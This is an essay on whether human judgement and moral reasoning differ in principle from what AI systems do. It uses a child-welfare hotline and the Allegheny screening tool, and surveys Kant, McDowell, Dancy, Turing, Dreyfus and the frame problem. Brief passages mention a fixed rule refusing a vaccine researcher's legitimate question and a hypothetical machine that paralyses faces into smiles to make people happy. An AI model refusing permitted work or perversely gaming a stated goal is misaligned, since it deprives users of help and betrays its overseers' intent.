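# Whether human judgement and moral reasoning differ in principle from what AI systems do

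## The claim that AI systems lack judgement, and what "in principle" means

Judgement is deciding what to believe or do in a particular case when no stated rule settles it. Many people hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems lack judgement, and conclude that a human must make certain decisions or at least oversee the system that makes them. Writers on war, medicine, management and public services have defended versions of this view.

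The claim that AI systems lack judgement can mean that they now fall short of human judgement or that they always must. Sparrow and Henschke's *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* reports the military analyst Paul Scharre's view that AI still struggles with complex, unexpected circumstances and with the moral dilemmas of war. The word "still" leaves open the possibility that AI will improve. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* describes keeping a human involved as a moral decision and "not a temporary safeguard". On that view, better machines would not remove the need for human involvement.

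### A call to a child-welfare hotline

Suppose a teacher calls a child-welfare hotline about a six-year-old pupil who has come to school hungry several times this month. This morning he mentioned spending the night home alone. The worker who takes the call looks up the family, and a program returns a risk score of 7 on a scale from 1 to 20. She must decide whether to send an investigator. The child may stay in danger if she does not, but an investigation would mean questioning a family that may have done nothing wrong, and another family may go without a visit because agencies cannot investigate everyone.

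The call is invented, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used such a score since August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the worker there has the caller's account, hundreds of items of administrative data about the people on the report, and the score, which condenses those data into one number. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day.

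If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. If the score is 12 or less and every child is seven or older, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The boy in the invented call is six, so no default applies and the worker sees only the score of 7. Allegheny County writes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the tool should "support, not replace, professional judgment".

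### The argument in five steps

The usual argument for keeping a human in the worker's chair runs like this:

1. Some decisions need a grasp of context, moral reasoning and the handling of unknown unknowns.
2. Algorithms lack these abilities.
3. Humans have them.
4. So a human must make such decisions, or oversee the system that makes them.
5. So that human is responsible for the outcome.

Contextual judgement means working out which features of a particular situation bear on what to do, and how. For example, how serious it is that the boy spent a night alone depends on whether his mother was in the flat next door or in a different city. Moral reasoning means identifying and weighing considerations such as the boy's safety, the family's claim to be left in peace and fairness to other families.

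An unknown unknown is a possibility that the decision maker has not thought of and so has given no probability. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) describes a more ordinary gap, where a team knows that some factor matters but does not know its value in the case at hand. The worker who wonders where the mother was has this ordinary kind of gap and can ask about it, which she could not do with a possibility that had never occurred to her.

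The conclusion that a human must decide depends as much on step 3 as on step 2, the failings of algorithms, though people usually focus on step 2. If algorithms are hopeless at context and the worker is no better, giving her the decision gains nothing, and the agency would do better to gather more information or change the procedure. Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) notes in passing that keeping humans in the loop assumes they decide better than AI, "which isn't always true".

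Step 3 also has to hold for actual social workers, who have only minutes for each call, and not for an ideal one with ample time. The evidence from Allegheny is mixed. The county reports that before it introduced the tool, different workers decided inconsistently. They sent investigators in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If the risk levels come from the model, those two figures partly measure disagreement with it and deserve some caution. The inconsistency between workers is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

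On the other side, a software fault made the tool show some wrong scores after its launch, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers followed these less often than the right ones, even when departing from the score required a supervisor's approval. The workers evidently had something to go on that the displayed score did not reflect, though that may have been extra information rather than a special faculty of judgement. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in Colorado, found fewer injuries among children when workers could consult a score.

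Even together, steps 2 and 3 do not quite establish step 4. A system without judgement might still get more cases right overall than a person with it, if most cases are routine and the person is tired. The phrase "a human must decide or oversee" also doesn't specify what the human is there to do. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* contrasts an instruction to send "complex cases" to a human, which leaves complexity undefined, with an instruction to escalate when the system cannot reliably determine some named fact. Only the second instruction gives the human a task and lets someone check whether she can do it.

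Some people would defend step 4 without claiming that humans decide better. They think a family facing an investigation has a right to have a person decide. That may be true, but it is a different argument and does not depend on step 2 or step 3.

Step 5, that the human is responsible, needs an unlisted premise that she had real power to change the outcome. In Allegheny she seems to have had some. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the automatic recommendation to investigate only 61 percent of the time between December 2016 and November 2018. But some call screeners told interviewers that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work required to disagree with it.

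Suppose the worker had the same job title but only thirty seconds per call and no access to the family's records, and her manager reprimanded her for every override. Blaming her for a missed child would then be unfair. If nobody else were fairly to blame either, there would be what philosophers call a responsibility gap. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a management paper, cautions that a human's approval does not by itself make an AI-assisted decision sound.

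### Three kinds of system

The word "algorithm" in step 2 covers systems that have little in common.

The oldest kind runs on hand-written rules. In child welfare, these are checklists. Experts choose the questions and the points for each answer in advance, a worker fills in the form, and the total gives the risk level. Most American agencies still depend on manual tools like these, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families.

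A statistical score gets its weights from data. Developers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best predict those outcomes. For the first Allegheny model they used nearly 77,000 reports from 2010 to 2014 and 800 recorded features. The Colorado tool is a logistic regression. It multiplies each recorded fact *x* by a learned weight *b*, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability *p* through the formula

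log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

In Allegheny, the developers divide the resulting probabilities into twenty bands, scored from 1 to 20. The weight of an earlier report to the hotline comes from fitting the model to past cases, not from someone deciding that it is worth three points. In a Californian comparison that the county cites, 74.9 percent of the children in a learned model's top risk group later entered foster care, against 50.3 percent of those in an equally large group selected with a checklist.

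A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and act as an assistant or agent. As an agent, it repeatedly processes the material so far, takes an action such as searching a database or asking a question, and adds the result to that material. At the hotline, such a system could process the teacher's own words, ask whether a relative was in the house, retrieve the family's file and write out reasons for a recommendation.

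An objection that is decisive against one of these systems may not apply to another. The Allegheny score cannot respond to the boy's remark about his night alone unless the data contain a column for it. This is a serious limit on the score, but it doesn't apply to a language model that has a transcript of the call. Similarly, people complain that language models make things up, such as a grandmother who doesn't exist, but a logistic regression doesn't have this fault, though it has many others.

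In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum borrow the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's contrast between judgement and "reckoning", the calculation that present computers perform. Reckoning, they write, is insensitive to context because it follows predefined rules and goals. This is a fair description of a checklist, but they apply it to AI in general, including machine learning, where it fits much less clearly. The predefined rules in a neural network specify how to multiply and add numbers, not how to respond to a family with hungry children. It takes further argument to show that fixed arithmetic produces a fixed response to every family.

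### What a system does, how it does it, and what it is

Suppose the worker and a language model both recommend a visit to the boy's home. Someone may still insist that only the worker exercised judgement. The difference could lie in what each would do across a range of cases, in how each reached its answer, or in whether each can care about the boy and be held accountable for a mistake. *Heavy is the Head*, an essay on judgement at work, similarly divides the complaint that "AI lacks judgment" into missing context, reasoning unlike a human brain's, and lack of accountability. It concludes that the first problem is shrinking, more data may yet solve the second, and the third will remain.

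Tests of behaviour can establish much about what a system does. A child protection agency could give the same thousand calls to its workers and to a language model and compare the answers, though it would need a standard to mark them by. Records show which children a court later removed from home, but not whether a visit was right given the burden it put on the family. People who agree on all the facts may disagree about that.

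Tests give indirect evidence about process. A pupil who can multiply and a pupil who has memorised the table will both say that seven eights are fifty-six, but asking for seventeen eighteens will tell them apart. Similarly, a tester can change the family's surname, which should not affect the system's judgement, or add a neighbour who sat with the boy all night, which should. Failing such tests shows that something is wrong with the process, while passing them rules out the cruder explanations but does not prove that the process is human-like. Process matters partly because it helps predict what the system will do in cases nobody has tested.

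Behavioural tests cannot settle the question of standing. In the paper that proposed judging machines by their conversation, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that another person thinks either. We grant that other people think because of how they behave, and he thought Jefferson would do the same for a machine that could discuss its sonnet well enough.

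This is a good reply to anyone who demands direct access to another mind. It is a weaker reply on answerability, which depends partly on things outside the mind. An employer can dismiss the hotline worker and a court can call her to give evidence, but neither can happen to a language model, however well it converses.

Many statements of the case do not separate the three. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a language model's judgement is "simply the next-token distribution", a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, and that the model does not evaluate truth or moral weight. These are claims about process. The same passage also makes a claim about standing, that errors carry no repercussions for the model. Someone could accept all of this and still find that the model made better decisions about which homes to visit. The claim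 about process also has a gap, because knowing that the output is a set of probabilities over text does not tell us what computation produced it, or whether that computation included anything that could be called weighing.

### What "in principle" can mean

An empirical claim about AI is about what systems can do now, so tests can confirm it and later systems can overturn it. An in-principle claim is that no AI system of a stated kind could have some ability or property, however much it improved. Step 2 of the argument could be either. If it is empirical, the case for a human at the hotline is empirical too, and the agency has to reassess that case with each new generation of systems.

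People have long mistaken the limits of existing machines for limits on all machines. Turing collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X included telling right from wrong, learning from experience and using words properly. He noticed that people seldom supported these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. He approved of the physicist Douglas Hartree's more careful reading of Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a Victorian design for a computer, could not originate anything. Hartree took the remark to be about the machines of the time and left open what later ones might do. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a reply to the philosopher's attack on the AI research of the 1960s, has a section on the "Empirical and A Priori Components" of Dreyfus's theses.

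Researchers still sometimes move from a finding about one model to a claim about all of them. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child-welfare agency to see whether language tools could use caseworkers' notes to track families' progress. They used Llama 3.1 because the notes were sensitive and the model could run on local machines. The tools helped to signal progress but missed developments that took a social worker's training to recognise. Moon and colleagues write that language models "cannot and should not" replace social workers' decision-making, because social work is inherently interpretive and context-dependent. The "should not" is a moral claim and may well be right, but the "cannot" needs an argument that interpretation is beyond any language model, which the shortcomings of one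 model do not establish.

In-principle claims differ in scope, and the widest cover all computation. Turing discussed one based on the theorem that any given digital computer will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or not at all. The theorem is sound, but, as Turing pointed out, people who make this argument only assert that human minds have no such limit. They would also have to show that whether to visit a six-year-old is one of those questions, and nothing suggests that it is. A claim about all computation must apply even to a computer that simulated the worker's brain in full detail, so anyone who makes such a claim about behaviour must explain what brains do that no computation could reproduce.

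Other claims concern one architecture, or way of building a system. These can be true and easy to prove. A formula with 800 inputs cannot respond to an 801st fact, however much data is added on the first 800. Fixing this requires a different system. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus listed three "non-programmable forms of information", one of which concerned context. At the time, programming a computer mostly meant writing its instructions by hand. Whether he was right about such programs is a separate question from whether he was right about systems that learn.

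In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita thinks engineers may solve the problems of invented facts and opaque reasoning, but that AI systems will continue to lack the moral knowledge people gain by living among other people. He also argues that triage in an overwhelmed emergency room is "too complex to compute", because its shifting mix of facts and moral demands "cannot be easily formalized". But something that cannot be easily formalized might still be formalized with difficulty, and his claim is about systems that manipulate weighted text and image data. It is a conjecture about an architecture, and it could be tested against physicians' decisions.

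*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) does not rest everything on such a conjecture. It makes the strong claim that intuition makes possible insights that AI systems cannot have, but it also offers a fallback: whether or not AI systems can pick out what matters in a situation, trained humans are extremely good at it. The fallback is enough to give the hotline worker a role today, but it is an empirical claim, and such advantages can disappear. Schneier (2025) recounts in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* that in chess, a good human paired with a good computer could for a while beat either alone, but later the best computer won.

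Schneier, a security technologist, does not expect this to happen with judgement. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, he writes, while "What's the right thing to do here?" is "a human-based question". This could be a prediction about ability or a claim about what "judgement" means. If the word means a decision by a being that cares and can answer for what it decides, then a system without those properties does not judge, however well it chooses which homes to visit, and no test result could show otherwise. Keith Douglas, commenting under the essay, asked whether Schneier's readers would consider a claim that a system was better at some ethical matter or reject it out of hand.

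People may define "judgement" as a certain sort of human decision, but this makes the argument circular. Step 2 becomes trivially true, since no algorithm is human. But step 1, that some decisions need judgement, then means only that some decisions need a human, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. To avoid this, a defender of the argument has to name something the worker contributes to the decision about the boy and explain why a machine could not contribute it too.

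## Whether judgement can be written down as rules

The hotline worker may contribute the ability to apply rules to cases. Her agency can write rules for her, but she still has to recognise that one of them covers this boy's night alone. If no further rule could tell her that, and computers can only follow rules, then she has an ability that no computer could have. Philosophers have defended both premises, but the first is much stronger than the second.

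### The regress of rules

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) gave the classic argument that judgement cannot be fully written down as rules. Kant called the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the faculty of telling whether something falls under a rule. Logic cannot supply rules for judgement in this sense, because applying those rules would require further rules, and so on without end (Allison, *Kant's Theory of Taste*, 2001).

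Under the rule "send an investigator if a parent leaves a young child without adequate care", the worker has to decide whether the boy's mother did that. The agency could add that leaving a child under eight alone overnight is inadequate care, but the worker must still decide whether he was alone if a neighbour had a key and looked in at ten. A definition of "alone" could mention neighbours, and someone would then have to say what counts as looking in. At some point the worker must see, without a further rule, whether the case fits. Kant thought people could sharpen this talent by working through examples but could not learn it from instruction. He remarked that a physician or a judge may know many excellent rules and still stumble in applying them.

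The regress argument is sound, because if applying a rule always meant consulting another rule, nobody could ever apply one. The same is true of machines. When a computer adds two numbers, its circuits carry out the instructions without consulting further instructions on how to read them. So following rules must rest on something other than consulting rules, but the argument leaves open whether that something has to be a human mind.

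It is harder to explain how the regress stops in the right place. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to "add 2", writes the series correctly up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, insisting that he is doing the same as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits his understanding of the instruction as well as ours. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, concludes that we can still be confident in our pupils because people share a sense of what is similar to what, along with interests, humour and ways of responding. On his view, even arithmetic depends on what people share in this way, rather than on a formula in their heads that keeps them on track.

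Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply the point to AI. They argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a capable machine may find a reading that fits the words but that we would reject. A machine with the goal of making people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles. Their best example comes from American football. In the 1890s, teams began linking arms in a V shape and charging down the pitch in front of the ball carrier. The rules didn't forbid this "flying wedge", or mention the skill and artistry that were the point of playing. The sport outlawed the formation because it made the game dangerous and dull.

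Badea and Artus recommend showing machines examples as well as telling them rules, in the hope that a machine will develop a virtuous character. They do not conclude that machines cannot be moral. But a machine has not grown up among people, so its sense of similarity may differ from ours in cases nobody has checked. It may then misapply what it was taught, like Wittgenstein's pupil who is told to add 2 and writes 1004 after 1000. This is a serious worry and a good reason to test such systems widely, though it does not show that every machine must go wrong.

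### Morality without a code

Something is codifiable if it can be stated as a finite set of principles that a person without judgement could apply correctly. McDowell denies that any mature moral outlook is codifiable. He argues that, however subtle the code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. He follows Aristotle, who thought that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part.

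McDowell's main example is kindness. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right, even if respecting it will upset another. In another case, a friend is in trouble on the night of an enjoyable party, and the right thing is to miss the party. But no fixed ranking of friendship above enjoyment will hold for every friend and every party. McDowell's virtuous person can instead see which fact about the situation matters.

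McDowell offers little direct argument that moral judgement can't be written down as rules. He says that codification should look implausible to "an unprejudiced eye", and uses Wittgenstein to attack what he sees as the prejudice, that acting consistently must mean acting on a principle someone could state. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, would answer that she already has such a principle. But applying it takes a good deal of judgement, so it isn't a code that could replace judgement. I think McDowell's claim is plausible, though he has not proved it.

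The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. His view, particularism, holds that a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another. Pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but if a man would enjoy watching a dog suffer, his enjoyment makes the act worse. Similarly, a mother's quick admission that her son was alone may speak well of her honesty, or it may reflect badly on her if she plainly sees nothing wrong with his being alone. If Dancy is right, no list of considerations can be correct if it treats each one as always counting for an act or always against it, and assigning each a fixed weight would be wrong too.

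### The argument against machine moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used these ideas against autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). The blog Philosophical Disquisitions sets out their argument as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
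3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

If we add the premise that whoever chooses targets in a just war must exercise moral judgement, it follows that armies should not use such weapons. This is an in-principle claim. Purves and his co-authors accept that they may be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "for future iterations of AI into perpetuity".

They mostly argue that moral judgement cannot be codified. Besides McDowell and Dancy, they cite philosophers who believe in moral principles but think that applying them takes judgement. They say much less about why a machine would need codified rules, and on this point they rely on Dreyfus, who attacked the assumption that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour from a system of formal rules. He argued that a computer needs a list of explicit instructions, and that no such list could capture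 the tacit, intuitive knowledge that people use.

Philosophical Disquisitions replies that engineers could build a machine without first stating the principles of moral judgement. A learning system can work out its own principles from a large set of sample cases, and an emulation of a human brain would copy the brain without anyone knowing what principles it uses. The blog also questions how much the conclusion matters. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 percent of the time. It is not obvious that an army should prefer the soldier. Purves and his co-authors answer with a separate argument, that the machine would still not be acting for the right reasons.

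### From "not codifiable" to "not computable"

A task is computable if some finite program gives the right output for every input. The argument about weapons works only if whatever cannot be codified also cannot be computed. Turing examined a similar step in 1950, which he called "the argument from informality of behaviour". He agreed that nobody can write rules for every eventuality. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault may light both at once. If she decides that stopping is safest, that decision may cause a new difficulty later.

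People conclude from this that humans are not machines. Turing thought they were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be aware of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person who has no complete set of rules of conduct may still be subject to complete laws of behaviour, which would make her a kind of machine.

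It is also hard to establish that no laws govern human behaviour. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. McDowell leaves room for the same distinction between laws that govern behaviour and rules that people follow. He allows that a physiological mechanism might explain why someone continues a series correctly, and objects only to the idea of a psychological mechanism that consists in grasping a rule.

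Dancy's point about pleasure is itself easy to compute. Let *p* = 1 if an act gives someone pleasure, and 0 if it does not. Let *c* = 1 if that person takes the pleasure in cruelty, and 0 otherwise. Then score the act with the formula

*s* = *p*(1 − 2*c*).

An act that gives no pleasure scores 0, one that gives innocent pleasure scores 1, and one that gives cruel pleasure scores −1. No fixed weight on pleasure alone can produce these scores, because the weight would have to be 1 for innocent pleasure and −1 for cruel pleasure. Pleasure counts in favour of some acts and against others, as Dancy says it does, but the scores can still be calculated with simple arithmetic.

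Someone who believes in fixed weights could rewrite the formula as *p* − 2*c*, which gives the same three scores. In this version, the sadist's pleasure still counts in favour of the act, but the cruelty outweighs it. Dancy would say the pleasure doesn't count in favour at all. This is a real disagreement in ethics, but it doesn't affect what a computer can do.

Sometimes no choice of separate weights works. Let *c* now record whether the act is cruel, whether or not anyone enjoys it, and let the score measure only what the pleasure adds or takes away. A cruel act that nobody enjoys then scores 0, so the weight on *c* must be 0. The weight on *p* must be 1, so the two weights add up to 1, but a cruel act that someone enjoys must score −1. The original formula still works, and a program can learn it from cases. If we fit the equation *s* = *ap* + *bc* + *dpc* to the scored examples, the only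 solution is *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *d* = −2, which is the original formula.

A particularist will reply that cruelty is only the first of many such modifiers. There is nothing wrong with an actor relishing the role of a cruel villain, unless he is really hurting the other actor. That would be wrong unless she has agreed to it, and the exceptions continue without end. These facts also combine, and thirty yes-or-no facts can do so in more than a billion ways.

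But a short program can cover a very long list, just as a child who has learned to add can add numbers that nobody has added before. The worker's brain is finite too. Turing reported estimates of the human brain's storage capacity between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits. If she can cope with an endless variety of families, then a finite system can do so, and if she can cope with only some of them, a machine needs to match only that.

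The particularist might answer that a brain works continuously while a digital computer works in steps. Turing replied that a computer need not match a continuous machine exactly to give the right sort of answer. To imitate a continuous machine that calculates π slightly imprecisely, a digital computer could choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, with suitable probabilities. Brains might still do something that no computation can even approximate, but showing this would require an argument about brains, and the uncodifiability of morality does not provide one. Even if some finite system can judge well, it does not follow that anyone knows how to build or train another.

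A better objection to the scoring example is that somebody had to decide that *c* = 1. *Ethics beyond Computation*, an essay in the journal issue *Persons Without Qualities*, edited by Davis and Scherz (2019), takes the Aristotelian view that many inputs to moral deliberation cannot be quantified, including the relevant features of a situation. If a person must first classify the pleasure as cruel, she has already made the moral judgement, leaving only arithmetic for the formula. This is a fair objection to checklists, but a language model can start from the teacher's own words, and converting those into numbers takes no moral judgement. Whether the model can then derive from those numbers something that serves the same function as *c* is an empirical question.

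### Whether a network's weights are rules

Someone might defend the 2015 argument by pointing out that a neural network is still a finite set of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. A clerk with no moral sense could in theory follow those instructions by hand and reach the same recommendation about the boy, so the weights may be a very long code after all.

The argument that machines cannot judge because moral judgement is not codifiable fails as it stands, whether or not a model's weights count as a code. If they do, then "codifiable" covers everything a computer can do, and the claim that moral judgement is not codifiable requires a proof that no set of weights could produce it. McDowell and Dancy offer no such proof, because they are concerned with principles that people could state and follow. If the weights are not a code, then a machine can operate without one,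 and the argument is wrong to assume that a machine could judge only if judgement were codifiable.

A very small network shows why weights are unlike moral principles. The formula

*s* = *p* − 2 × max(0, *p* + *c* − 1)

gives the same scores as *p*(1 − 2*c*) in all four cases, because the part after the minus sign is zero unless *p* and *c* are both 1. The numbers in the formula never change, but the effect of pleasure on the score does. No single number in it means that pleasure is good or that cruel pleasure is bad. A large network has billions of weights, and its developers do not choose them one by one. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. He also explained how a machine with fixed rules of operation can learn. The rules that change are of a humbler kind and hold only for a time, and he compared the arrangement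 to the Constitution of the United States.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, apply the uncodifiability argument to machine learning itself. They grant, for the sake of argument, that training could give a system the morals of a nice teenager, with good habits that work in routine cases, but they deny that it could have *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom a mature adult uses when habits and principles are not enough. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums, and then get the chance to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life. An adult may see that breaking the promise is forgivable. Groff and Symons expect a machine to treat the promise as binding, as a stubborn adolescent would.

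Their reason is that a system trained on examples of two principles would have no way to rank them when they conflict. A third set of examples could teach it to rank them, but they ask whether that ranking would itself need ranking. This is Kant's regress again, and the same answer applies. Developers can train one system on whole cases in which honesty and kindness conflict, so that no separate system has to choose between them. The trained system may not rank them well, but it is easy to try the geranium case on a language model. Groff and Symons also say that the wise human has *phronesis* "by stipulation", and that it is by definition something no program can capture. An opponent can accept that definition and question whether any actual person has *phronesis*.

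### From lists of rules to explained principles

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models could tell when to break a rule. They collected 148 short cases about three rules, which forbid jumping a queue, interfering with other people's property, and "cannonballing" into a summer camp's pool. They compared the models' answers with those of people in the United States. Of 86 people, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, while 5 percent would let someone skip an airport queue to catch a flight leaving in three hours.

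The researchers invented the pool rule, so nobody could have memorized its exceptions. When the rule was meant to keep noise down, 70 percent of people let a child jump in to escape a bee. When it was meant to protect artwork from splashes, only 32 percent excused a small child who jumped quietly but made a big splash.

Jin and colleagues found that leading a model through a series of questions about the case improved on the best existing model by 6.2 percent on F1, a measure of accuracy. The models are long out of date, but the design of the test is still of interest because the researchers built the cases by varying whether the act defeated the rule's purpose, who gained from it and who lost. People's answers varied with these features in fairly systematic ways, so exceptions to these three rules, at least, follow some pattern.

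At least one company has since changed how it instructs its models. Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, according to Fortune (2026). Its newer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and contrasts following "clear rules and decision procedures" with cultivating good values and judgement. It lists harmful values, limited knowledge and a lack of wisdom as separate causes of bad behaviour. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that models need to understand why the company wants certain behaviour to exercise good judgement in new situations. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the document runs to 84 pages and that its main audience is Claude. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI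 Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it directly in training, to generate examples and to rank responses.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also combines firm rules with general principles and with defaults that a model can depart from in the right context.

Both companies have in effect accepted McDowell's point that a list of rules will not cover every case, but not that this puts judgement beyond a machine. Their methods do not require anyone to write a complete set of rules first, which counts against the 2015 premise as a description of how people build AI systems. This is not evidence that the training works. The documents state the companies' aims, and 84 pages of explanation need interpreting just as a rule does. A model could learn all of it and still apply it in an unexpected way.

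Both companies still use some fixed rules. Azar mentions that Claude's constitution keeps hard constraints, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons, and OpenAI keeps firm boundaries of its own. A fixed rule will occasionally give the wrong answer, such as refusing a vaccine researcher's legitimate question. Such errors may be worth accepting where a single mistaken exception could kill a great many people, and hospitals and armies give their human staff such rules for the same reason.

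## Telling what is relevant in a situation

Even a well-explained rule is no help until someone notices the facts it applies to. Suppose the teacher mentions that the boy is six, that he spent the night alone and that his jumper is red. The worker focuses on the first two facts and barely notices the third. People do this so easily that hardly anyone thought it was difficult until researchers tried to build machines that could do it. The difficulty, which philosophers call the frame problem, is how to determine what is relevant to a decision without checking everything that might be. Some philosophers have argued that people, or living things in general, can do this but that no algorithm can.

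### From a puzzle in logic to Dennett's robots

The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower puzzle. In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will be able to talk to the friend. They could not complete the proof until they added, among other things, the assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after opening the telephone book.

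The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with an example about painting and moving an object. Suppose someone paints a red chair blue and then carries it into the garden. One formula describes how painting affects colour, and another describes how moving affects position. Together they imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving a chair changes its colour. A programmer can add a formula for each property an action leaves unchanged, but *M* kinds of action and *N* properties need almost *M* × *N* of them. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 formulae.

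Researchers wanted a single default rule instead, that things stay the same unless there is evidence that they changed. A conclusion drawn from this rule, such as that a chair is still the same colour after being moved, has to be withdrawn if it turns out that someone carried the chair into a vat of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. Logics that allow conclusions to be cancelled took years to get right, but the encyclopedia now describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

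In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a wider problem with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out to save the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces all the consequences of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones and ignore the rest. The bomb goes off while this robot sits outside the door, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore.

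The third robot fails because it has to examine each fact before ignoring it, which saves no time. More knowledge would not help. Dennett imagines that the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb stays on the wagon as it moves. The robot would still have to find that number among all the others, such as the probability that the room contains no live elephants.

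Dennett called this "everyone's problem" and did not think it counted against AI in particular, because people manage it and nobody could explain how. People also manage it imperfectly. He pointed out that they can plan carefully how to get a piano upstairs and still run into obstacles they could easily have foreseen.

### Anything might be relevant

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the problem was more basic than slow robots, because any of a person's beliefs might turn out to bear on a question. No sensible list of risk factors for child welfare would include a bus strike, but a strike matters if the boy's mother works evenings across the river and the buses stopped at ten. Fodor described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. He took it to be a fundamental barrier to explaining in computational terms how people settle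 what to believe.

A system could search a huge number of beliefs quickly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page, out of billions, that mentions both bananas and mandolins. We still need to explain how a system could tell that those were the things to look up.

Fodor's standard may be too high for people as well. In *So how does the mind work*, a reply to Fodor, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor models open-ended reasoning on what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. Everyday common sense achieves much less, Pinker argues, so the gap between people and computational models may be an illusion. Fodor answered such appeals to human limits by saying that those limits do not explain how people decide where to stop looking. He is right, and psychologists still have to explain it.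 But an agency choosing between the worker and a machine wants to know which of them more often thinks of the buses, and the worker may not think of them either when she has only a few minutes for the call.

### Dreyfus on being involved in a situation

In the 1970s, programmers tried to get round the problem with stereotypes. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky proposed giving a program descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing it Would Require Making it More Heideggerian*, Dreyfus (2007) replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. To do that, it would need another description of which facts identify parties, and so on. He thought researchers had hidden the difficulty by working in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where they had fixed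 in advance the few features that could matter.

According to Dreyfus, people escape this regress because they never start from meaningless facts. They have bodies, needs and skills, and are already doing something, so the world appears to them as a set of things to respond to. Someone leaving a room normally goes out through the door without first observing it and inferring its function. Drawing on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that when a person learns her way around a city, she stores what she learns in how the city looks to her, not as a list of facts. Similarly, an experienced hotline worker may hear that something is wrong in a teacher's account before she can say what it is.

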